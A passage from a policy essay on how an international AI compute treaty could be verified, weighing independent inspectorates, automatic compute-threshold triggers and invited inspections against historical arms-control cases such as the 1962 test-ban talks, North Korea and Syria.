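Supporters of an independent inspectorate can also point to past treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties with more than two members, an international organisation provided the inspectors under 47.4% of the mechanisms, compared with 4.9% in two-state treaties. The states in two-state treaties inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms.

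Proponents argue that two countries can manage inspections of each other, but a treaty with many members would need hundreds of such arrangements. They also argue that a government finds it harder to dismiss the findings of a neutral secretariat as politically motivated.

*Who Watches?*, by another team at the event (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), covers the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements instead of 33. International organisations provide the inspectors for only 21% of all the mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. The team takes this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. However, 13 is a small sample, and several mechanisms can come from the same treaty.

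These figures cover who carries out inspections, not who may start them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, can carry out a challenge inspection but can't start one. And even in larger treaties, members inspect each other under slightly more than half of the mechanisms. The data are a reason to give a treaty with many members an international inspectorate, but they don't show whether the inspectorate should choose where to inspect.

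A new inspectorate would also go against the trend. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Continuous monitoring and automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need, leaving aside whether governments would ever agree to one. They propose a new organisation rather than extra duties for the IAEA. It would resemble the body that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, especially in how it involves industry. Unlike that body, it would rely on continuous monitoring, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does. In their data, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

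A Global AI Monitoring Network would first collect data on power grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators chose to send. The organisation would then carry out on-site inspections when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked for one, and it would also routinely visit the most important facilities.

The proposal includes an automatic right of challenge. If a measurement of computing activity crossed an agreed threshold, an inspection would follow without any state having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the violator's patron is a great power. They conclude that verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". The argument is even stronger for a compute treaty, because the suspect may itself be a great power.

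Others at the event also thought triggers were promising. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores how intensively treaties check compliance, and one of the score's six variables is how automatic inspections are. According to an analysis published by Uppsala University (2026), reporting duties and trigger-based checks could transfer to advanced AI models, but deep access to systems and training data would probably be much harder to put into practice and to justify.

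An automatic trigger is only as independent as its data. The test-ban treaty has its own sensors, but much of the data in the proposed AI network would come from power companies, cloud providers and governments. A state that wanted to hide a cluster could pressure its companies to send false figures. Export records are less vulnerable to this because the seller's government can supply them, but they wouldn't reveal chips that a country had made for itself.

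Intelligence from other states could fill some of these gaps. Some treaties protect the collection of this intelligence by forbidding interference with another state's satellites and sensors, but all ten such clauses in the Uppsala data are in two-state treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this protection would be new and useful in a treaty with many members. The version of Article X on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website already includes it, along with a ban on deliberate concealment. But intelligence has to be interpreted, so it works better with analysts who have discretion than with a trigger that fires at a fixed number.

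### Where to set the threshold

Ten thousand H100s can break the training limit in the MIRI draft in 28 hours. A trigger that requires two days of heavy traffic between chips would go off 20 hours after that.

The trigger would work better against a cluster of a thousand H100s, which would need about twelve days to reach the limit. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 31 hours. The trigger would then miss this cluster too, even though nobody had tampered with an instrument or changed the treaty.

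Operators could also work around a known threshold by training for 47 hours, saving the model, letting the traffic drop and then resuming training. Negotiators could count total traffic over a month instead, but ordinary work at a busy data centre might then set off the trigger, and too many false alarms would soon discredit it.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, raises a more basic problem. Developers can make some models more capable without a new training run by giving them more compute when they answer questions. An instrument that detects training would miss this improvement however well negotiators set the threshold. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs so much power and so many chips, but he doesn't expect training compute to remain a good proxy for capability permanently.

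Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months and say inspection procedures would need continuous revision. Somebody would therefore have to keep updating the thresholds that trigger inspections, which the paper leaves to later work to calibrate. If every member has to agree to a change, one state can keep an outdated threshold in place. If the supervisory body's staff can change thresholds alone, they regain much of the discretion that automatic triggers were meant to remove.

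Politics would also affect the choice of the first threshold. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Governments would probably bargain over a compute threshold in the same way. Still, an automatic trigger would let them have this argument before anyone was under suspicion.

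### Pressure on the staff

Governments will try to influence how the supervisory body uses any discretion it has. A large member can threaten to withhold money or cooperation if inspectors look too closely at its data centres. Strong legal powers don't remove the problem. The IAEA can demand special inspections, but North Korea refused one and the agency never demanded one in Syria.

Governments can also pressure the body into an inspection. An inspectorate without spies depends on governments for much of its information about hidden sites, and they can choose what to pass on. The United States could send the body many reports about China and none about American allies, and the body would make American accusations under its own name. Its staff might follow every rule and still inspect one side far more than the other. A treaty could require supporting evidence from a second source before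 an inspection, though this would sometimes protect a state whose secret only one informant knew.

Staffing makes the body even more dependent on others. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation already loses expertise because its staff may serve for only seven years. A compute inspectorate might struggle to hire people who could tell a disguised training run from ordinary work, and those it did hire might hope for jobs at the companies they inspected.

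Governments may influence the supervisory body, but that doesn't mean they would be more impartial acting alone, since they openly pursue their own interests. If the body had to publish its criteria and explain its choices, favouritism would at least be easier to see. It still couldn't make a hostile government cooperate. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly argues that even if AI needs such an agency, it would not be enough to resolve the geopolitical problems.

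### A treaty with only two members

A treaty between the United States and China might have no neutral body. Most two-state treaties have done without one, and the obvious way to set one up would be to give each country half the seats on its board. Either country could then block an inspection on its own territory by refusing to agree to it.

Daley's proposal is designed for these two countries. Each would have to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to accept a cap. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would receive some of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation.

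The secretariat would thus request inspections itself, without a complaint from Washington or Beijing. Daley doesn't say how its staff would decide whether to request one if the American and Chinese members disagreed, or whether the inspected country could refuse. He treats the two-state treaty as a simplified case, because a working treaty would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Those countries could also supply staff who were neither American nor Chinese, although both governments would still have to trust them.

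Daley's concern about espionage also weakens one of the best arguments for an inspectorate, which is that a body combining many kinds of information can find things that no single report reveals. Some of those things it has no right to know. Daley points out that it might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of harmless-looking reports, and when the laboratory's next model is due from power use, hiring and satellite images together. A government that feared this would send less data. The other side would then have more doubts about compliance and demand more access.

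Daley would give the secretariat only narrowly specified records and let the inspected country check what the secretariat had collected, kept and passed on. This should make the secretariat easier to accept, but worse at finding a hidden cluster from scattered clues. Article X on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives the technical body more information, including intelligence from governments and tips from whistleblowers. The body must still protect the secrets it learns, and its inspectors may tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty.

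Two rivals may find automatic triggers easier to accept than a secretariat with wide discretion. Daley wants both sides to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They could do the same for inspections at declared sites, for example by requiring one within hours if a meter stops reporting. Neither government would then have to persuade a divided board to approve an inspection while the evidence disappeared. Undeclared sites have no meters, so the secretariat's staff would still have to decide when a few uncertain reports justified requesting an inspection.

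## The case for letting a suspected state invite inspectors

A supervisory body that suspects a hidden cluster has to work from limited, indirect evidence such as shipping records and power lines. The government that controls the building can let inspectors in. If that government is innocent, it can probably also prove its innocence, because the operator has purchase records, access logs and electricity bills that outsiders rarely see.

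Suppose China suspects that 1,000 H100s in an American data centre have trained an illegal model. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, the chips would need about twelve days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the records show that the operator first switched them on two days ago, they can have performed only about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a sixth of the limit. The American government could show this to a visiting inspector in an afternoon, while Chinese intelligence might need months to find it out.

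An invitation also spares both governments a public accusation. The worried government can ask for reassurance without revealing its sources, and the suspected one can present the visit as its own idea. FAS explains that under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the Executive Council must inform every member when a state seeks clarification through it, but two states that deal with each other directly may choose whether to tell the council. A compute treaty could also allow private questions, which a state could answer by inviting inspectors. This would not require a council vote, and neither government would be publicly embarrassed if the inspectors found no AI chips.

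Supporters can go further and argue that the right to invite inspectors is useful even when a government doesn't use it. An honest government that can easily clear itself will do so, so other governments can treat a refusal as a sign of cheating. The nuclear test-ban talks of the 1960s show how hard it is to write this idea into a treaty.

### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

The main difficulty in those talks was underground testing, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted the right to inspect the sites of tremors of uncertain origin. In April 1961 they proposed twenty inspections a year, according to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The Soviet Union expected the inspectors to be spies, and in November it proposed that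 each country monitor the others with its own instruments.

On 16 April 1962, eight countries outside both alliances offered a compromise: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962) includes their two-page memorandum.

Under this plan, national observation posts would send their data to an International Commission of a few highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries. Every member would have to give the Commission the facts it needed to establish the nature of a suspicious event. To do so, a member "could invite the Commission to visit" its territory or the site. If the Commission still couldn't reach a conclusion, it would tell the country concerned which points needed urgent clarification. The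 Commission and the country would then discuss what else might help, including an on-site inspection, and the country would give "speedy and full co-operation". The Commission would send its assessment to all members, who would be free to decide what to do about the treaty.

The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiations, and the United States and Britain accepted it as one of several bases. In its reply of 19 April, the Soviet government took the memorandum to mean that states would decide for themselves whether to invite the Commission, but the American and British negotiators thought it required states to accept inspections.

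The two sides argued about this on 3 May, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962). The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, argued that the word "could" made inspection depend on an invitation. He said the later promise of cooperation did too, because it referred back to the paragraph containing that word. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, maintained that inspections were obligatory. According to Tsarapkin, Dean had already said that inspection merely by invitation would be "entirely meaningless".

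Neither reading quite fits the text. The paragraph Tsarapkin relied on obliges members to supply the facts, and a country could hardly do that if it refused a visit when nothing else would settle the matter. But the memorandum doesn't give the Commission a right to enter without consent. Its sponsors left a great deal open, and Dean himself quoted the Ethiopian delegate's remark that it was "not a blueprint for a treaty".

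At the next meeting of the same subcommittee of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the British chairman asked whether the Soviet position was that an invitation "may" be extended or that it "will" be. The Soviet delegate Zorin had said that his country could invite scientists in individual cases, but only on its own invitation "and not somebody else's", roughly as the English interpretation put it. The wording matters because "may" commits a government to nothing, while a government that promises to invite inspectors whenever the evidence is unclear has accepted something close to compulsory inspection, even though it still issues the invitation.

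In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, American negotiators reported that the Soviet side would not discuss the observation posts or the membership of the Commission until the United States accepted "invitational inspection". The Americans thought they could cope with this for now, but they were more worried that the Soviet Union might produce a draft treaty based on its reading of the memorandum, which would put them in a difficult position.

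In February 1963, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and accepted a commission of scientists like the one in the memorandum. The United States still wanted more inspections, and the partial ban signed that August had no verification provisions. The dispute over inspections may not have been decisive. UNIDIR quotes Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, as saying that a complete ban could have been negotiated and verified but that President Kennedy didn't expect the Senate to ratify it.

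### Verification by challenge

In April 1966, NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid* reported a continued deadlock over underground tests, with the United States insisting on international inspections and the Soviet Union refusing to have foreign inspectors on its soil. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, tried to resolve this with "verification by challenge". A state that suspected another would ask it for an explanation. The suspected state could supply information or invite inspectors, but nobody could force it to do either. If it failed to remove the suspicion, the challenger could treat that as grounds for leaving the treaty.

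The term "challenge" is confusing today because Myrdal used it to mean a question, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a visit that another state demands. Her main addition to the memorandum was a clear consequence for refusing. The eight nations had said only that members would be free to decide what to do after the Commission reported.

Sweden also argued that a test ban would need very few inspections. Its delegate, Edelstam, said that controls should deter violations rather than gather intelligence, and that a deterrence level of 10% was enough (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifteenth Meeting*, 1967). By Swedish calculations, observers would mistake an earthquake for an explosion only once in fifteen years, and a British method of analysing tremors could reduce inspections to one every two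 years. Edelstam accepted that other investigators might set different political requirements and get different results.

Myrdal later told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the committee's successor, that even a 50% chance of detection might be an unrealistically high standard, and suggested discussing 30% or 10%. Even a low chance of detection adds up if a cheating state has to take the risk repeatedly. A state that carried out ten secret tests, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, would have about a 65% chance of being caught at least once. The argument is weaker for training compute, because a state may need only one illegal run.

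The Swedish figures also suggest that invitations are likely to work when questions are rare. A government questioned once every two years can easily invite inspectors each time, and a refusal will stand out. False alarms about hidden clusters could be far more common, since many factories and warehouses use a lot of power for innocent reasons. A government questioned every week might start refusing just to avoid the trouble.

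In April 1969, Sweden proposed treaty text for a ban on underground tests. It revised the text in *Document de travail formulant des suggestions quant aux dispositions éventuelles d'un Traité* (1971), but neither version became a treaty.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that a site in China hides an illegal cluster. If honest governments always invited inspectors and cheats never did, an invitation would reduce that probability to zero and a refusal would raise it to 100%. Governments are less consistent than that, but their responses can still be informative. If honest governments invited inspectors nine times out of ten and cheats did so once in ten, a refusal would raise the probability to 50% and an invitation would lower it to about 1%.

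Honest governments are also likely to invite inspectors. Those with nothing to hide will do so first. The governments that haven't then look worse on average, so one with only a minor embarrassment to hide will prefer to invite inspectors too. This continues until only the cheats refuse. Economists call this unravelling and use it to explain why a seller with good products will disclose their quality without being forced to.

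The argument fails if the host chooses where inspectors go. Suppose a campus has ten data halls, with illegal chips in one of them. If the government decides which hall to show, it can invite inspectors without any risk. Cheating governments will then issue invitations as readily as honest ones, and an invitation will leave the analysts' estimate at 10%, where it started. If the inspectors pick three halls at random when they arrive, they have a 30% chance of choosing the one with the chips. If they can enter all ten, a cheating government has to refuse or get caught.

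Letting a suspected state choose the inspection date would help it cheat. Ten thousand H100s can exceed the training limit in the MIRI draft in 28 hours, so a government could invite inspectors for the following week, finish the run, copy the model elsewhere and move the chips. The inspectors would find an empty building, and the government could cite their visit as evidence of compliance.

Secrets cause the opposite problem by making honest governments refuse. The suspicious building might belong to an intelligence agency, or to a company afraid of losing its latest model to a foreign competitor. A government may also refuse because it expects one visit to lead to demands for many more. If honest governments invited inspectors only four times in ten, and cheating governments still did so once in ten, analysts would learn little from a refusal, which would raise their estimate from 10% to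 just 14%.

The Soviet Union was in roughly this position in 1962. It objected to foreign inspectors on its territory unless it had invited them, citing espionage. If it had refused a visit to the site of an unexplained tremor, American analysts could not have told whether it was hiding a nuclear test or keeping foreigners away from a missile base.

Negotiators could make invitations more informative. They could require the host to open a whole campus or district and let inspectors choose the buildings on arrival. They could set a deadline, so that an invitation counted only if inspectors could enter within, say, 36 hours of the question being raised. If they agreed in advance on managed access, honest governments with secrets could invite inspectors at less risk. Governments could also issue standing invitations before anyone was under suspicion, so that a later refusal would break a promise.

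A refusal must also have consequences. Myrdal's sanction, leaving the treaty, would be drastic for training compute because it would free both sides to train whatever they liked. A milder rule would count a refusal towards the "credible information" that the MIRI draft requires for a challenge inspection. A suspected government would then have a good reason to invite inspectors, since refusing might lead to an inspection on somebody else's terms.

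These repairs, however, take away most of the control that made an invitation attractive to the host, because the inspectors choose the place, the treaty sets the deadline and a refusal leads to a compulsory inspection. The Soviet government of 1962 would certainly have objected to such terms. If a wary government easily accepts the terms of an invitation, its rivals will probably learn little from the inspection.

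### Governments that invited inspectors

South Africa came closest to meeting these conditions. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so the IAEA was already checking its nuclear material. De Klerk's government now invited the agency to examine the former weapons programme as well, and officials offered access to any place at any time, within reason.

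Inspectors visited the sites where South Africa had made and stored its weapons, interviewed staff, and examined the shafts it had dug in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. They also compared its enrichment plant's records with the uranium it had declared. They found no sign that it had kept a weapon or that its account of the dismantling was false.

South Africa's records were essential because inspectors couldn't see weapons that no longer existed, but they could at least check whether all the uranium was accounted for. Inspectors could try something similar with training compute by comparing the operator's declared work with the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity they used. This would require records that the operator couldn't easily forge and a government that wanted to be believed, as South Africa's did. It had already decided to give up its weapons and had a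 lot to gain from proving it.

Romania's invitation also concerned past activity. In 1992 the government that had replaced the Ceaușescu dictatorship asked the IAEA for a special inspection, a type of inspection the agency can initiate itself. Inspectors confirmed that the old regime had secretly separated a very small amount of plutonium in 1985, in breach of its safeguards agreement. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council for information, and Romania faced no punishment.

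This invitation was unusually easy to issue because any embarrassment fell on a regime that had already been overthrown. A compute treaty might see similar cases after a change of government, or after a country discovered that a company had run an illegal cluster on its territory. Governments will be more willing to report such breaches themselves if they expect lenient treatment in return.

### When the victim invites

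South Africa and Romania invited inspectors to examine their own conduct. Other governments have invited them because they believed someone else had done something wrong. Such a government usually has good reason to help the inspectors, but it can only open places it controls, which don't include the culprit's laboratory.

Britain invited inspectors after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. It asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a technical assistance visit, which a member can request on its own territory. The team took blood samples from the Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill, as well as samples from contaminated places, and sent them to laboratories that the OPCW had approved. In April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Its public summary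 did not identify who had made or used the agent.

The visit settled a question on which other governments would otherwise have had to trust a British military laboratory. It could not establish whether Russia was responsible, because that would have required evidence from Russia.

Ukraine's invitation in March 2014 achieved less. The Vienna Document, a set of rules under which states in Europe, North America and Central Asia share information about their armed forces, encourages a state to host visits to areas where military activity may be causing concern. As Russian forces took control of Crimea, Ukraine used this provision to invite unarmed observers, and more than twenty countries sent them. The observers could travel in other parts of southern and eastern Ukraine. Ukraine also had the right to invite them to Crimea, but it no longer controlled the roads there, and armed men repeatedly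 stopped them from entering.

Although the observers couldn't get into Crimea, other governments learned from the attempt that somebody was keeping observers out. But they learned much less about what was happening inside than they would have from a successful visit.

Victims of a compute treaty breach might invite inspectors for similar reasons. Suppose Malaysia discovered that a foreign company had secretly trained a model in a rented data centre near Johor. It could ask inspectors to count the chips, copy the surviving logs and help establish that an illegal run had taken place. If the company had already moved the model to its own country, inspectors in Malaysia could not recover it, and they might struggle to prove which government had known about the run.

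These four invitations are weak evidence of how a government with an active secret programme would behave. South Africa and Romania were disclosing work that had ended, while Britain and Ukraine were accusing someone else. Governments tend to invite inspectors when they expect to benefit from the result, so a record of successful visits doesn't show that cheats would expose themselves by refusing.

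### The power to open a private building

A government can offer inspectors access to a building only if it has the power to enter. Companies own most of the chips that inspectors would want to see, and an owner might refuse to let anyone in. Without suitable laws, a government that sincerely invites inspectors could still spend weeks in court seeking access.

New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* covers a related case. If another member of the test-ban treaty asks New Zealand to clarify whether a breach has occurred somewhere in the country, but has not requested an on-site inspection, a police constable may enter the place and carry out a "clarification inspection". The constable has the same powers there as an international inspector.

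In New Zealand, a judge or certain other court officials can issue a search warrant for a place if the person in control of it might not consent, and the police may use reasonable force to get in. The foreign ministry can also demand information and documents, and anyone who fails to supply them without a reasonable excuse faces up to a year in prison. These powers would help New Zealand meet the treaty's 48-hour deadline for answering another member.

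New Zealand still carries out this check on itself. The Act doesn't bring foreign inspectors into a clarification inspection, so another government has to trust the New Zealand police. That may be enough between friendly countries, but China would be unlikely to accept an assurance from American police that a warehouse in Nevada contained no H100 chips.

The Act gives international inspectors a right of entry during a formal on-site inspection under the treaty. They and the police can then enter without a warrant if they can't get one immediately and waiting would create a real risk of frustrating the search. A law for invited inspections of data centres could combine the two procedures. When another state raised a doubt, the police could secure the building at once, and the government could then bring in inspectors from the supervisory body without asking the owner's permission.

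### Outside evaluators in AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to offer access voluntarily. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

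Under these pledges, as in an invited inspection, the organisation under scrutiny chooses to let outsiders in. The same reasoning about refusals also applies, because a company that keeps evaluators out may look worse once its main competitors have let them in. Evaluators who spend months inside a company should learn far more about its training runs than an inspector on a two-day visit.

But the companies made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them without breaking a treaty. The promises give no foreign government the right to send an inspector, choose a site or see a report. A company also can't offer access to clusters it doesn't own. If the United States were training a model in a secret military data centre, evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI might not find out about it, however well they did their work.

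The arrangement could still help a future treaty. Companies and evaluators would have to work out how someone can examine a training run without getting a copy of the model, and a government that had seen this done safely might be less afraid to invite inspectors. For China to rely on the results, though, the evaluators would have to answer to a body in which China had a say, and they would need access to government data centres as well as company ones.

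## Which triggers have been used in practice

By 2021 no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection, and none appears to have done so since. The OPCW, which would send the inspectors, completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States in the summer of 2001.

In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection there. By 2023, according to Chalmers and Wingo, American officials had concerns about Iran and Myanmar. They had talked to both governments informally and appealed to them in public, but they hadn't even used the formal clarification procedure.

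A week after the chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France carried out air strikes on Syrian targets instead of requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one. The three governments evidently thought their evidence justified air strikes, so doubts about it can hardly explain why they didn't ask for inspectors.

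The OPCW investigated Syria by other means. Its Director-General sent a fact-finding mission in 2014 with the Syrian government's consent, and in 2018 the members voted to set up a team to identify who was responsible for attacks. In 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were behind several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council then told Syria to declare its remaining weapons and production facilities. When Syria failed to do so, the other members suspended some of its rights.

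Treaty members can therefore act against a violator without anyone requesting a challenge inspection. But an illegal training run, unlike a chemical attack, leaves no victims to reveal it, so a compute treaty would depend more heavily on someone requesting an inspection.

### Questions instead of inspections

States seem to handle most doubts under the Convention in private. In 2003 Britain told the other members that it had questioned several of them about gaps and oddities in their declarations, always informally and in confidence. Some had corrected their declarations, and some had invited British officials to visit a facility. In other cases Britain accepted that it would never be completely sure, because accurate information about past activities no longer existed. It said it would use the formal procedure if a state refused to cooperate, and would request a challenge inspection without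 consulting first if a concern was serious and urgent enough.

After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain still didn't use the formal procedure. It asked Russia through diplomatic channels to disclose its programme for making Novichok, the type of nerve agent used in the attack. Russia replied that Britain should have asked formally and provided "material evidence". Britain and its allies expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. The OPCW's members never settled whether Russia had broken the Convention.

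States did ask Russia formally about the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020. After the OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok agent, 45 members made four requests, asking Russia what it had done about the incident, what it had concluded, what it would do next, and where its planned cooperation with the OPCW stood, including an invitation for a technical visit to Russia. As Chalmers and Wingo note, the members did not directly ask whether the Russian state had used a chemical weapon, which gave Russia an opportunity to blame somebody else.

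Russia questioned whether the poison was Novichok, published confidential correspondence with other governments, and sent its own questions about Navalny's treatment in Germany. France, Germany, Sweden and Britain answered them. By May 2024, Navalny had died in a Russian prison, and the two sides had been exchanging statements for over two years without settling anything.

In October 2023, Germany and six other states asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, in combat in Ukraine. Russia said it hadn't and asked Germany what it knew about the incidents. Germany and Russia then took their questions to the Executive Council. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

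A formal question costs much less than an inspection, but these exchanges suggest that it achieves little against a government determined not to answer. They also make Britain's preference for private questions look sensible, at least for minor problems. If a data centre's register entry were wrong by a few hundred chips, a private phone call might well be enough to resolve it, but a government hiding a whole cluster would have a strong reason to lie.

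### Russia's complaint to the Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can call a formal meeting of the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. By 2024 members had held only two such meetings. Cuba called the first in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. The meeting ended without a definite conclusion, and Cuba did not pursue the matter.

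Russia called the second formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in June 2022, four months after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It objected to Ukrainian laboratories that received money from the US Department of Defense. Representatives of 89 members attended. Russia submitted 23 working papers, 13 of which were versions of its original questions, and attached 184 pages of scanned documents. The United States and Ukraine brought in scientists and lawyers who had worked on the projects and who addressed every area of concern, but not every question. The members reached no consensus.

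Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. In the vote on 2 November 2022, only Russia and China supported the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even without the three vetoes, because a resolution needs nine votes in favour.

None of the ten countries without a veto that heard the complaint supported an investigation. The United States claimed that Russia's allies had circulated a statement about the outcome of the earlier meeting before that meeting began. If that is true, Russia was probably more interested in making the accusation than in getting an answer. Governments could make similar requests under a compute treaty during a war or a trade dispute, so a high number of requests would not by itself mean that the system was working well.

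### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The IAEA has used its own powers against at least one unwilling government. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990 from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. The waste indicated that there was plutonium North Korea hadn't declared, and the plutonium indicated that there was waste inspectors hadn't seen. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared the two to gloves that don't match. The samples also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, though it admitted to doing so only once.

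The agency still needed to know where to look for the missing waste, and it learned much of this from American intelligence. In September 1992 two agency officials visited a building near the plutonium plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a lower storey, by then hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Other pictures showed workers covering a second site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees.

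Blix first tried to get access by invitation. A North Korean minister had earlier invited agency officials to see any site, declared or not, and Blix asked to visit these two and take samples. He thought North Korea would find this less dramatic than a special inspection. The minister didn't refuse at the time, but North Korea didn't grant permission, so the invitation was no use once inspectors wanted to see something important.

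On 9 February 1993, the agency formally requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea said they were military sites. Blix took the dispute to the Board of Governors, where his staff showed the satellite pictures in a closed session. According to an oral history from PNNL, the Board had never seen such a presentation, and the pictures were enough to win its support. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to allow access, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

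The inspectors never got their samples. According to the IAEA, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty but allowed only limited checks. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it might have made. An agreement with the United States that October froze the plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

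Although North Korea kept inspectors out, the agency did what supporters of own-initiative inspections want. Its staff noticed a discrepancy, chose two places to inspect and demanded access, without needing a government to request it. Blix told the UN General Assembly in November 1993 that the agency hadn't accused North Korea of diverting nuclear material for weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The Board could still find the country in breach, because refusing the agency's demand was itself a breach. Under a compute treaty with the same rule, the supervisory body could act against a state for refusing access, without first proving what was in the building.

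The agency was less independent than it looks, though. It found the discrepancy itself, but it would have struggled to name the two sites if the United States had kept its satellite pictures secret.

### Syria and the power the IAEA didn't use

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Days later, Syria demolished what was left, bulldozed the site and put up a new building, according to *Syria's Reactor* (Clawson and Schenker, 2008). IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles. Satellite pictures and purchasing records also pointed to a reactor. Syria then refused to let the inspectors return.

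Outside experts soon pressed the agency to demand a special inspection. Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the agency had exhausted voluntary requests. Heinonen (2010), the agency's former head of safeguards, made the same case in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. He noted that the agency had attempted only two special inspections, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea. He attributed the low number partly to a Board decision of the early 1990s that such inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", which some people had taken to mean that the agency never needed to use the power. Heinonen thought special inspections should be rare only because most states cooperate, and that the agency should demand one whenever it reached an impasse.

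The agency's head, by then Yukiya Amano, had the authority to request a special inspection. He called it "one of the options", according to The National's *IAEA considers forced inspection of Syrian nuclear site*, but said that for now he would keep asking Syria to cooperate. In 2011 he instead concluded from the evidence he already had that the building was "very likely" a reactor, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. That June, the Board found Syria in breach for not declaring it.

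This was a reasonable decision given what Amano knew. Syria would almost certainly have refused a special inspection, and the agency could reach its main conclusion without one. North Korea had also shown how badly such a confrontation could go.

What inspectors found in 2026 makes the decision look more doubtful. President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, and in July 2026 the new government told the agency about a site that Syria had never declared and invited inspectors to examine it. They had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). La Nación's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* reports that around 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods. A reactor could have turned some of that uranium into plutonium for a weapon.

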